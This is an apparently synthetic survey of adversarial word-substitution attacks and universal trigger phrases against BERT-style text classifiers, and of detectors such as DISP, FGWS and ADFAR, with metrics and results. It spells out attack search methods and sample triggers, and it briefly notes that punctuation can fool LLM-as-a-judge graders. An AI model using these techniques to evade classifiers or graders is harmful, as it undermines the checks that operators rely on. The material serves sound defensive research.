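# Detecting adversarial text: word-frequency, trigger and logit-based detectors, and why an alarm does not give the correct label

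## Adversarial sentences and how their detection is measured

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Research on adversarial text relies heavily on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative and classifiers that sort news items by topic. These classifiers are neural networks. Some are small networks that researchers train from scratch, such as convolutional networks (CNNs) and LSTMs. Others are BERT and its relatives, language models already trained on a very large body of text, which researchers then train further on labelled examples.

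Such a network ends in one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one: for logits $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, print the logits for a hostile film review: 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive", which works out at a 99.9% probability of "negative". An attack program then changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly". The logits become −1.85 and 2.17, and the classifier labels the review positive with a probability of about 98%.

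The altered review is an adversarial sentence, a term that also covers longer texts. Somebody has changed it so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, but a reader should still take it to mean the same thing. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. A word-substitution attack swaps a few words for near-synonyms until the label changes.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter example. The classifier under attack, built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, labels the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a probability of 99.9%. Replacing "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" changes the label to negative, with a probability of 56.3%. The new wording is odd, but most readers could still work out that the reviewer enjoyed the comedy.

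Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the definition out. Let $F$ be the victim classifier and $F^*$ an oracle that always knows the true label. An altered text $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a successful adversarial example of the original $x$ if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}})$$

and if it also passes a list of constraints on how far it may differ from $x$. The classifier must therefore have been right about the original. The constraints are things a program can check, for instance that a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector) places the two texts close together.

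The formula has no term for the true label of the altered text. It relies on the constraints to preserve the meaning, which they do not always do. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), 20 volunteers judged 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Agreement was lower in *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), where annotators gave the expected sentiment for 90% to 96% of the originals across three sets of reviews, but only for 79% to 85% of the altered versions. Researchers still score defences against the original's label, so for a minority of adversarial sentences a reader might dispute the "correct" label.

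### The attacks used as tests

Studies of detection repeatedly use four attacks or close variants of them. In all four, the attacker sends texts to the victim classifier and reads the probabilities it returns, without seeing its parameters or training data.

The genetic attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of altered copies of a text. In each round it favours the copies that most raise the probability of the wrong label, splices pairs of them together and swaps another word in each result. It stops when one copy flips the label. Against an LSTM classifying IMDb film reviews, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average.

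Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. For each word, it picks the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then replaces words one at a time, starting with those for which both this drop and the word's own influence on the output are large, and stops when the predicted label changes.

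*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack called TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to find the ones that matter most to the model's prediction. It then replaces those words with neighbours from a word-vector space in which synonyms lie close together, provided the part of speech matches and the sentence stays similar in meaning. Changing about 6% of the words reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 90.9% to 13.6%.

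BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. A replacement can fit the context but change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good", so a filter screens the proposals for similarity to the original. Some versions also insert words.

A universal trigger differs from all of these because it is one fixed phrase that an attacker can add to many different texts to push them to the same wrong label (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*).

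### Robust training, certified robustness and detection

In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sort defences against word-level attacks into three kinds. One is to train a more robust classifier, most often through adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial sentences to the training data. Adversarial training has had mixed results on text. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews and found no gain on the test set, although the new model classified nearly all the added reviews correctly. Ren and colleagues reported an improvement.

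*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) benchmarked an undefended BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 91.54% on the clean sentences and 6.59% under the TextFooler attack, which means the attack flipped about 93 of every 100 sentences that the classifier had got right. A standard form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only to 8.73%. Methods that temper the classifier's confidence during training did better. Adversarial training is difficult partly because it needs the worst alteration of each training text, and finding that alteration takes a slow search because words are discrete.

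Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. A classifier is certified robust on a text, in the definition given by *SAFER* (2020), if it outputs the correct label for every combination of allowed substitutions:

$$F(x') = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in S_x$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $S_x$ is the set of texts that the allowed synonyms can produce from $x$. Nobody can check that set one text at a time. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put the median IMDb review at $10^{31}$ possible variants. They get round this by drawing, for each word, the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its allowed substitutes, and then calculating layer by layer how far the network's output can move while the input stays inside the boxes. If even the worst output in that range gives the right label, no combination of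 the listed synonyms can flip it. Training the network to keep the range narrow gave 75% accuracy on IMDb under adversarially chosen substitutions, against 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly altered copies.

The guarantee holds only for the synonyms on the list. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) object in *S-GBT* that many certified methods assume the defender knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic. Shen and colleagues describe the box method's results on large pre-trained language models as catastrophic. Bouri and colleagues reach 90.7% certified robust accuracy on a set of Yahoo questions, but their derivations cover only LSTMs and CNNs.

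Detection avoids most of this by leaving the victim classifier unchanged. A separate procedure, the detector, inspects the incoming text or the classifier's response to it and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Mozes and colleagues argue that existing defences mostly required advance knowledge of the attack and retraining from scratch, whereas their own detector and an earlier one called DISP work with the classifier as it stands. The detector itself may still need training. Mosca and colleagues, for example, train theirs on a set of texts, half of which are adversarial.

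Whether detection alone is enough also depends on how the classifier is used. Yoo and colleagues point to companies that classify reviews in bulk to learn what customers think. An adversarial review does not come from a genuine customer, so even its correct label would distort the results, and it makes sense to discard the review. A service that must give its user an answer for every text cannot do that. Shen and colleagues have this second situation in mind when they call the inability to classify flagged sentences the key issue with detectors.

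### Three questions about a suspicious text

A suspected adversarial text raises three separate questions: whether somebody altered it, whether the victim classifier's label is wrong, and what the right label is. These are easy to confuse because in the standard example the text has been altered, the label is wrong, and the reader can see what it should have been.

A wrong label and an attack can each occur without the other. In the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, BERT classifies 91.9% of the IMDb test reviews correctly, so roughly one unaltered review in twelve gets a wrong label. When an attack fails, the text has changed but the label is still right. Garg and Ramakrishnan count an attack as failed if the program has worked through every word without flipping the label. Alzantot and colleagues count it as failed if the program runs out of rounds or would have to change more than a fifth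 of the review.

Attacks often fail. Against BERT on IMDb, Yoo and colleagues report success rates of 99% for TextFooler and 64% for BAE, but only 11% for a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on similarity. On AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, BAE succeeds 14% of the time, so about six in seven attempts leave the label correct.

An alarm at a failed attack is correct if the detector is meant to report tampering, and the company tallying reviews would want that alarm, but it is a mistake if the detector is meant to report wrong labels. Most tests avoid this question by discarding failed attacks beforehand. When Yoo and colleagues included them, their detector's performance dropped sharply on BAE and the stricter TextFooler, but hardly at all on PWWS and ordinary TextFooler, which seldom fail. They add that some failed attempts are nearly identical to the clean text,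 so it is unclear whether a detector could or should tell them apart.

An alarm marks a sentence as adversarial but does not give its correct label. Label recovery, which assigns the adversarial sentence the label that is correct for the original, takes an extra step. The usual approach is to try a corrector, which changes the flagged sentence and passes it back to the victim classifier to be labelled again.

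### Counting alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 texts, half of them adversarial, with the following (invented) result.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Clean texts | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of adversarial texts that raise an alarm: 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that do so: 50 of 500, or 10%. Precision looks at the alarms instead and asks how many are right, here 400 of 450, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

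$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 84.2%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. Mosca and colleagues use F1 as their main measure but report recall next to it, on the grounds that a missed attack can have serious consequences. One trap for readers is that Yoo and colleagues describe their "true positive rate" in words that fit precision. Their F1 scores only come out right if the figure is recall.

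Many detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean texts. To make detectors comparable, Yoo and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of clean texts raise an alarm, and Mozes and colleagues set theirs so that no more than 10% do on a validation set. That is a high false alarm rate for any system that receives a lot of clean text. AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing yields 50%.

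All these figures measure the detection of tampering. The clean half of Yoo and colleagues' test sets includes reviews that the victim classifier mislabels without any attack. An alarm on one of these reviews counts as a false positive, even though a warning about the label would have been justified.

Restored accuracy measures how well a defence recovers correct labels. Mozes and colleagues compute it by running attacked texts through their defence, which replaces suspicious words, and counting how many of the transformed texts the victim classifier labels correctly. Interpreting the result requires the classifier's accuracy on clean texts and its accuracy under attack with no defence. Restored accuracy cannot be computed for a detector that only raises alarms, however high its AUC.

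The even split in the table follows common practice. Mozes and colleagues repeatedly draw as many clean texts as they have adversarial ones. Mosca and colleagues use balanced test sets, most of which contain 500 texts, and Yoo and colleagues aim for a roughly one-to-one ratio in their main experiments. When attacks are rarer, precision and F1 fall, but the true and false positive rates stay the same.

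## Detection by word frequency, 2019 to 2021

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented DISP, one of the earliest detectors for adversarial text. DISP marks the words it classifies as altered, replaces them and passes the repaired text to the victim classifier. They describe it as the first defence for text that works without retraining the classifier. DISP does not use word frequencies, but it is included here because Mozes and colleagues compared their frequency-based detector, FGWS, with it.

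### DISP: finding altered words and replacing them

DISP uses two BERT models. The first, the discriminator, examines each token (a word or part of a word) separately. BERT converts token $t_i$ into a vector $T_i$ that reflects the surrounding words, and a linear classifier computes one score for "unaltered" ($c=0$) and one for "altered" ($c=1$):

$$r_i = \arg\max_{c \in \{0,1\}} \left( w_c \cdot T_i + b_c \right)$$

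The token counts as suspect if $r_i = 1$.

The second model, the embedding estimator, receives the two tokens on either side of a suspect token, but not the token itself, and estimates the vector of the missing word. DISP then replaces the suspect token with the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to the estimate. This may not be the original word, but Zhou and colleagues assume that a word of similar meaning is enough for the classifier to get the label right.

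The discriminator learns from texts that the researchers altered. Some alterations change letters, so that "Old-form moviemaking at its best" ends in "beast" or "bets". Others replace the whole word, either with a random one ("aggrandize") or with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a vector space ("way"). The tests used the same kinds of alteration. For each test text, the researchers made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed BERT's label or, if none did, the one that left BERT least confident. This search is much cruder than those of PWWS or the genetic attack.

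DISP was good at spotting misspellings but poor at spotting real words in the wrong place. On SST-2, its discriminator's F1 for individual tokens was 93% for inserted letters but only 51% for near-neighbour swaps. On the much longer IMDb reviews, F1 for near-neighbour swaps was 20%. DISP still restored much of the accuracy BERT had lost. Across all five kinds of alteration, it raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 80.8% on SST-2 and from 85.7% to 93.1% on IMDb, compared with 92.3% and 94.3% on clean text.

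The repaired IMDb reviews were classified almost as accurately as clean ones, even though the discriminator found only about a fifth of the near-neighbour swaps and four out of five tokens it flagged had not been changed. Zhou and colleagues credit the richer context in long documents. Many of these reviews may also have been so close to the boundary between the two labels that almost any further change could push them back across it. Some later evidence supports this explanation. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a random 5% of the words in adversarial news items was alone enough to reverse about 63% of the successful attacks, averaged over three attack programs.

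On SST-2, accuracy was 80.8% with the estimator's replacement words. When Zhou and colleagues instead restored the original word at every position the discriminator had flagged, accuracy was 84.3%, so imperfect replacements account for 3.5 points of the lost accuracy. The remaining 8-point gap to clean accuracy comes from altered words that the discriminator missed.

A bad replacement can also cause a wrong label. In one sentence, the attack had misspelled "disappointment", the only word that expressed the reviewer's opinion, and DISP replaced it with "that". The classifier then labelled the negative review positive. In another, DISP correctly identified a misspelled "funny" but replaced it with "silly", and the classifier labelled the positive review negative.

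DISP marks individual tokens, so a user who wants an alarm for the whole sentence has to decide how many marked tokens should trigger it. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, counted a sentence as adversarial if DISP marked at least one token in it. On 500 adversarial and 500 clean sentences from MR, another set of film reviews, recall was 92% and precision was 68%, which implies false alarms on about 43% of the clean sentences.

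### Substitutes are rarer than the words they replace

Mozes and colleagues found that attack programs consistently replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". They attacked 2,000 IMDb reviews and the whole SST-2 test set, then counted how often each replaced word and each substitute occurred in the classifier's training data. The table gives the means of the natural logarithms of those counts for attacks on RoBERTa. "Random" is a baseline that replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms.

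| Dataset and attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Cohen's d | Substitutes seen in training | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2, random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

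For PWWS on IMDb, a mean of 6.9 corresponds to a word that occurs about 1,000 times in the training reviews, and 4.4 to one that occurs about 80 times. Some substitutes never occur in the training data and could have produced the whole effect, so the last two columns exclude them. Without them, the gap hardly changes on IMDb but shrinks by more than half on SST-2, so much of the signal on SST-2 comes from words the classifier never saw in training.

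Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly picked substitute is rarer than a randomly picked replaced word about 76% of the time when d is 1.0, and 61% of the time when d is 0.4.

Mozes and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the two groups differ ($H_1$) and if they do not ($H_0$):

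$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)}$$

A Bayes factor above 100 counts as extreme evidence for a difference. The reported factors all exceed $10^{55}$, and the one for PWWS on IMDb exceeds $10^{5182}$. These values are large enough to establish that the difference exists, but they also grow with the number of words in the sample, so they are a poor measure of how useful the difference is. The smallest factor is for the genetic attack on SST-2, where the effect size d is only 0.4.

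The random baseline shows the widest gap, although it doesn't use the classifier. This suggests that the rarity comes mostly from swapping in synonyms, because common words tend to have rarer synonyms. PWWS picks substitutes for their effect on the classifier, and its substitutes are the least unusual of the three.

The pattern also held when Hauser and colleagues attacked a different model, BERT, on different data, AG News and Yelp reviews. The median word that TextFooler replaced in AG News occurred 736 times in the training set, and the median substitute 18 times. For PWWS the numbers were 889 and 24. They also noticed that most substitutes are relatively more frequent in a class other than the correct one, which FGWS does not take into account. Among the words that TextFooler replaced in AG News, 67% were most typical of the correct topic, but only 25% of its substitutes were.

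### How FGWS works

Rarity alone would be a poor sign of an attack, since ordinary reviews are full of names, slang and unusual adjectives. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) therefore replaces the rare words and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Let $f(X)_y$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ for the text $X$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the log frequency of word $x$ in the training data. The procedure has five steps.

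1. Classify $X$ and note the predicted label $y$.
2. Select every word with $\phi(x) < \delta$, where $\delta$ is a frequency threshold.
3. For each selected word, collect candidates: its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
4. Take the most frequent candidate $x'$ and put it in place of $x$ if $\phi(x') > \phi(x)$. Call the resulting text $X'$.
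5. Classify $X'$ and raise an alarm if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

Mozes and colleagues set the alarm threshold $\gamma$ to meet the 10% limit on false alarms. They choose $\delta$ by testing eleven values on validation texts that they have altered with a simple synonym attack. FGWS therefore needs no training of its own, but tuning $\delta$ requires some adversarial examples.

In the romantic comedy example from the previous section, PWWS altered the phrase so that RoBERTa labelled it negative, so $y$ is "negative" and $f(X)_y = 0.563$. FGWS selects "impertinent" and "odoriferous" as rare, and the most frequent candidate replacements happen to be the original words, "smart" and "sweet". RoBERTa gives the repaired phrase a 99.9% probability of being positive, so $f(X')_y = 0.001$. The drop of 0.562 is the evidence for an alarm, and the new label is correct.

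Given the same phrase, DISP changes "a" to "the" and "impertinent" to "little" but leaves "odoriferous" in place. The phrase is still classified as positive, with a probability of 79.3%.

FGWS can restore the correct label without finding the original word. When the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", RoBERTa's label went from negative to positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the label went back to negative. DISP replaced "then" with "that", which left the label wrong.

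Alarms and label changes do not always coincide, because the alarm depends on how far a probability falls and the label depends on which class is most probable after the repair. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the detector may well raise an alarm, but the repaired text is still labelled negative. If it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the label changes, but a detector with a threshold of 0.1 would not raise an alarm.

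### Results against DISP

The main comparison used RoBERTa, which correctly classifies 93.4% of clean IMDb reviews and 94.9% of clean SST-2 sentences. DISP and FGWS had almost equal false positive rates, at 9.4% and 9.3% on IMDb and 11.9% and 11.4% on SST-2. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Restored by DISP | Restored by FGWS | Recall of DISP | Recall of FGWS |
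|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

Mozes and colleagues attempted label recovery with FGWS from the start, as their columns for restored accuracy show, although the method is usually grouped with detectors. Others later paired it with a separate corrector. FGWS uses the text $X'$ for both detection and label recovery. PWWS lowered accuracy on IMDb by 52 points, and FGWS restored 34 of them, or about two-thirds. Under the genetic attack on SST-2, it restored less than two-fifths of the lost accuracy. FGWS and DISP were practically level there, with DISP slightly ahead on recall.

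FGWS, a rule with two thresholds and a thesaurus, beat DISP's pair of BERT models on IMDb, which is still impressive. It helped that DISP also has to cover misspellings, which FGWS ignores. It also helped that FGWS looks for replacements in WordNet, where the PWWS attack finds its substitutes, so the original word should often be among the candidates.

To check whether frequency matters to the method, Mozes and colleagues also ran a simpler version on the CNN and LSTM classifiers. It replaces only words absent from the training data, each with a random similar word that does appear there. For the CNN on IMDb under PWWS, this version raised accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4%, while FGWS raised it to 70.2%. Most of the harm evidently comes from words that appear only rarely in the training data.

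FGWS lowers accuracy on clean text only slightly on average. On IMDb, accuracy changed by 0.0 points for the CNN, +1.0 for the LSTM and −0.2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2 it fell by 1.8, 2.9 and 1.8 points. FGWS still raised false alarms on some clean texts. One reviewer wrote "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd to any fan", and FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". With a few other changes, this was just enough to turn RoBERTa's label from positive to negative. In a sentence about a Tony Hawk skating video, FGWS replaced "hawk" with "pitch", "shore" with "sea" and "techno" with "music", and that label changed too. In both cases, accepting the repaired label would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

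With stricter limits of 1% and 5% on false alarms, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial reviews on IMDb, depending on the attack and the limit. On SST-2, it caught 31.7% to 67.2% of the adversarial sentences.

Film reviews have only two labels. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested both methods on tasks with more than two labels in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*. The figures below are for BERT, averaged over five attacks.

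| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Restored by DISP | Restored by FGWS | F1 of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 2 | 91.9 | 14.6 | 66.6 | 82.0 | 91.8 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.9 | 65.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 76.7 | 15.5 | 52.4 | 63.8 | 88.8 |

FGWS beats DISP on all three datasets, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy on IMDb and 78% and 79% on the other two. On Yahoo! Answers, its F1 is 88.8%, but the restored accuracy is only 63.8%. Much of that gap arises because BERT mislabels almost a quarter of the clean questions, but a reader who saw only the F1 would still greatly overestimate the accuracy of the labels.

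### Attacks that use common words

FGWS can only act on words below its frequency threshold. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "just the same old killings" to "just the same ancient killings", and RoBERTa's label flipped from negative to positive. "Ancient" is rarer than "old", but it still occurs about 160 times in the training reviews. FGWS replaced nothing in the review, and the label stayed wrong. A substitute can escape FGWS if its frequency is above the threshold, even if it is rarer than the word it replaces.

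Mozes and colleagues anticipated this problem. In preliminary experiments, they restricted the attacks to substitutes about as frequent as the original words. They observed that this weakened the attacks substantially because few candidates remained, but they published no figures and left the matter to future work. The result partly addresses the problem, but it does not show how well FGWS detects the attacks that still succeed, and it applies only to attack programs that draw on a fixed list of close synonyms.

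Like BAE, BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, but it requires much less similarity to the original text. Hauser and colleagues found that its median substitute in AG News occurred 344 times in the training data, against 585 times for the median word it replaced. On Yelp the numbers were 3,398 and 4,521. The attack still flipped 79% of the labels on AG News and 93% on Yelp. But people who saw its substitutions in context rated them only 2.55 on average for preserving meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.47 for TextFooler. Context-based attacks do not always use common words. BAE's median substitute in AG News occurred just four times. Researchers began to test FGWS systematically against context-based attacks in 2022.

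People can find common substitutes that preserve a text's meaning. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed 170 IMDb reviews that 43 crowdworkers had altered word by word to try to fool RoBERTa. They kept only examples in which other people still recognised the original sentiment. The log frequency of the crowdworkers' substitutes was on average 0.6 lower than that of the replaced words, with an effect size (d) of 0.2. For automated attacks on the same reviews, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 and d from 0.5 to 0.8. In the human attacks that succeeded, d was 0.1, so word frequency gives a detector very little evidence of them.

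Those human attackers also needed only about 11 queries to the classifier per example, whereas one of the automated attacks needed about 140,000 per success on IMDb. The study compares word choices and does not report how many of the human examples FGWS would catch. Even so, it weakens the argument that avoiding rare words must make an attack much less effective.

Attacks that rewrite whole sentences may replace rarer words with more common ones. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, studied film reviews that a neural network had paraphrased into a different sentence structure, keeping the 1,489 cases in which the paraphrase changed a sentiment classifier's output. They observed that the paraphrases tended to use safe, common words. For example, "knee-jerk reactions" became "various responses", and "responses" is more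 than twice as frequent on the web as "reactions". A detector that looks for rare words would be more likely to flag the human version than the paraphrase.

Their own detector combines word frequencies with the coherence of the text, its length, repeated phrases and patterns of word classes. It distinguished originals from paraphrases with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier method. It was built only to make this distinction and does not provide a corrected label.

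None of the attackers so far knew about the detector. Wang and colleagues let the attack program target the classifier and FGWS together, so that it could search for substitutions that survive the repair. They tested a CNN on AG News that was 92.1% accurate on clean text and between 35% and 44% accurate under attack with no defence. FGWS raised accuracy under attack to between 76% and 80% when the attacker did not know about it, but only to between 43% and 51% when the attacker did. Wang and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the attacker can keep to high-frequency words. They tested only one small classifier on one dataset, and they were promoting a rival detector. Even so, this is the most direct evidence on the question that Mozes and colleagues left open, and it suggests that attacks which evade FGWS remain strong.

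### Replacing rare words at random

FGWS follows a fixed rule, so the same word in the same text always gets the same replacement. An attack program can therefore try one substitution after another and find which ones evade detection. Bao and colleagues make this argument against fixed defences generally, and their own method, ADFAR, uses randomness.

ADFAR reverses the order of the steps in FGWS. First, a small output layer added to the victim classifier classifies the sentence as adversarial or not. If it raises no alarm, the classifier's original label stands. If it does, ADFAR selects the rare words and enough random others to make up 30% of the sentence. It replaces each with a synonym chosen at random from the 10 most frequent of its 20 closest synonyms. The classifier then labels the new sentence, and this label is final.

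ADFAR lacks the main convenience of FGWS and DISP because it requires retraining the classifier on clean sentences, adversarial sentences produced by TextFooler, and randomised copies of both. With BERT as the victim model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 66.0% on MR and from 12.4% to 89.2% on IMDb, and accuracy on clean text rose slightly on both. DISP reached 42.2% and 82.0% in the same tests. Because ADFAR was trained on TextFooler examples, its results against other attacks matter more. On MR, its accuracy was 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under the genetic attack, both higher than under TextFooler.

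Bao and colleagues also tested their method without the alarm, applying the randomised replacement to every sentence rather than only to flagged ones. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 72.8% on MR and from 73.8% to 82.6% on SST-2. On clean text, it fell from 86.6% to 85.0% on MR and from 92.3% to 90.6% on SST-2. The alarm prevents needless rewriting of clean sentences, but an adversarial sentence that it misses keeps its wrong label.

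## Universal triggers and planted trapdoors, 2021

The attacks in the previous section need a new search for every text. With a universal trigger, the attacker searches once and reuses the result on other texts. Wallace and colleagues put the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of the positive sentences in SST-2, leaving the sentences themselves unchanged, and an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of the negative sentences lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

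Two years later, in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2021), Le, Park and Lee presented DARCY, a detector designed for universal triggers. The paper revises their earlier *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020). They first tested these triggers on a CNN that classifies film reviews. Adding two tokens reduced its accuracy to between 0.2% and 2.8%, depending on the dataset and the class under attack. TextFooler, which tailors its changes to each text, reduced the same CNN's accuracy to between 25.9% and 70.4%.

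### One phrase for a whole dataset

Let $f$ be the victim classifier, $x$ a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues define the trigger $t$ as the phrase that minimises the average loss over all the texts:

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

Here $t; x$ is the text with the phrase in front of it, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier gives $\tilde{y}$ a high probability. An ordinary attack minimises the loss for a single text, so it can exploit that text's peculiarities. A phrase that achieves a low average loss has to work almost regardless of the text that follows.

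The search starts from a filler phrase such as "the the the". For each batch of texts, the program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how far the loss would fall if another word replaced one in the phrase. It swaps in promising words and moves on to the next batch. Unlike the four attacks described at the start, this requires access to a model's parameters. Longer phrases lower accuracy more. On the positive sentences, one word reduced it to 46% and ten words to 13%. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a hostile review would change what the review says.

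Once the trigger phrase has been found, anyone can paste it into a text without technical skill or access to the classifier. It may also work on classifiers that were not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues showed this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, accuracy on pairs where the first implies the second fell from 89.5% to 0.03% for a model used in the search, and from 90.9% to 0.5% for a model that was not.

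"Nobody" works because, of all the words in SNLI's second sentences, it is the most strongly associated with the label "contradiction", and the models have learned to rely on it. The search is hardly necessary here. When Wallace and colleagues picked "no" just for its association with contradiction, one model's accuracy on the implied sentences fell to 2.3%. SNLI is a less clear-cut example than the film reviews, since a reader might also feel that "nobody" changes the meaning of the sentence after it.

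Triggers do not transfer to every kind of classifier. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on the language model RoBERTa before training it for any task. They found phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay", apparently left over from web pages in RoBERTa's training text. Their best set of triggers succeeded 49.9% of the time on average against classifiers that work by having the language model fill in a blank ("It was ___"). Against conventional classifiers with an added output layer, the success rate on SST-2 was 12.0%, hardly better than the 10.8% for random words. An attacker seems to need a model trained for a similar task to attack a conventional classifier.

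Fixed phrases also mislead much larger models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when grading answers, accepted responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, in up to 35% of cases. Attackers also use a search much like the one above to optimise the suffixes they add to chatbot prompts.

### Odd words and natural triggers

Reusing a phrase saves the attacker work, but a service that receives many texts could notice the same strange words at the start of unrelated reviews. Even a single text may be enough to reveal the trigger. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the SST-2 training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in normal inputs. FGWS uses the same kind of signal, low word frequency,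 to detect word substitutions, but the signal is far stronger here.

Song and colleagues then made triggers more natural by searching through the outputs of a text generator rather than through single words, which restricted them to phrases that resemble English. One such phrase, "combined energy efficiency", reduced an LSTM classifier's accuracy on negative sentences to 20.0%. When allowed eight words, their method reduced accuracy on these sentences from 82.6% to 8.6%, while the older method reduced it to 2.9%. Human raters judged 44% of the texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the old triggers and 83% for unaltered text. The new triggers are therefore slightly weaker but considerably harder to notice, though most still look odd.

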